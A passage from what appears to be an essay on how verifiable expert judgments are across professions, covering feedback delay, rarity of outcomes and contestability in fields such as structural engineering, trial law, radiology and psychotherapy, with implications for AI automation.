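| Newborn intensive care: was there an infection? | medium | hours to days | low | Kahneman and Klein for the blood test; the rest is an estimate |
| Radiology: was the disease there? | medium | days to years | low to medium | estimate |
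| Venture capital: what did the investment return? | low | years | low | Catalini and colleagues for the delay; the rest is an estimate |
| Structural engineering: did the building stand? | low | decades | low | estimate |
| Trial law: did the client win? | low | months to years | high, as a measure of the lawyer's work | estimate |
| Teaching: did the pupils learn? | medium | a year for exams, decades for careers | high | estimate |
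| Psychotherapy: did the client get better? | medium | months to years | high | Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink for contestability; the rest is an estimate |
| Public policy: did it work? | high | years | high | Catalini and colleagues for cost and delay; contestability is an estimate |

Building collapses are too rare to teach structural engineers much about whether a design method is safe. Suppose that one building in 100,000 collapses each year, and that a new design method would double the risk. Engineers would have to watch a million buildings of each kind for a year to see about ten collapses among the ordinary ones and twenty among the new ones. Instead, they check designs against building codes and computer simulations, which a program can do in minutes. Earlier engineers based these on tests, theory and investigations of past failures, so the automatic check still relies on a great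 deal of expert judgment.

Verdicts are cheap to look up, but chance and the strength of the case affect them at least as much as the lawyer does. It would take about 1,600 trials each to tell a lawyer who wins 55% of comparable cases from one who wins 50%. Most lawyers handle far fewer in a career, and most disputes settle before trial. A developer could pool the results of thousands of lawyers, but would then have to adjust for the strength of each case, which requires legal judgment.

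In teaching and psychotherapy, a developer can shorten the delay by using an earlier measure, such as an end-of-term exam or a questionnaire after each session. But earlier measures are easier to score well on without doing the job, since a tutor can raise exam scores by drilling old papers and a therapist can get good ratings by agreeing with the client. The result comes sooner but is easier to dispute, because someone has to decide how well the exam measures learning.

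### Tasks on both sides within one job

Shanteau listed professions in which experts tend to perform well and professions in which they tend to perform badly, and physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists. A physician may be excellent at recognizing a rash but poor at predicting which patients will keep taking their pills, because she sees the rash clear up but rarely learns who stopped taking the pills.

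Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink use psychotherapy as their example of contested judgment, yet marriage and family therapists score 5 to 7 points above the median occupation in the index. One reason is that physical jobs pull the median down to about 29. Another is probably that therapists write notes, schedule sessions and fill in insurance forms, tasks that software can check. An AI system could take over much of that paperwork without any evidence that it could counsel clients.

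When a radiologist finds a tumour on a scan, a laboratory can test a tissue sample and say within days whether the radiologist was right. Radiologists also advise patients on whether to have a small spot biopsied. If the patient never has the biopsy, the only check is whether the spot grows over the following years. If she has it and the spot proves harmless, doctors may still disagree about whether the advice was sensible. Similarly, a program can check a tax preparer's income totals, but whether a spare bedroom counts as an office may remain uncertain unless an auditor asks.

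Trial law varies most in how easily its outcomes can be checked. A program can confirm in seconds that a cited case exists and that a quotation matches it. A judge rules on a motion within weeks or months and gives written reasons that a model could learn from. A jury's verdict arrives later and gives no reasons. For many clients, the most important advice is whether to accept a settlement, and once they accept, nobody finds out what the jury would have decided.
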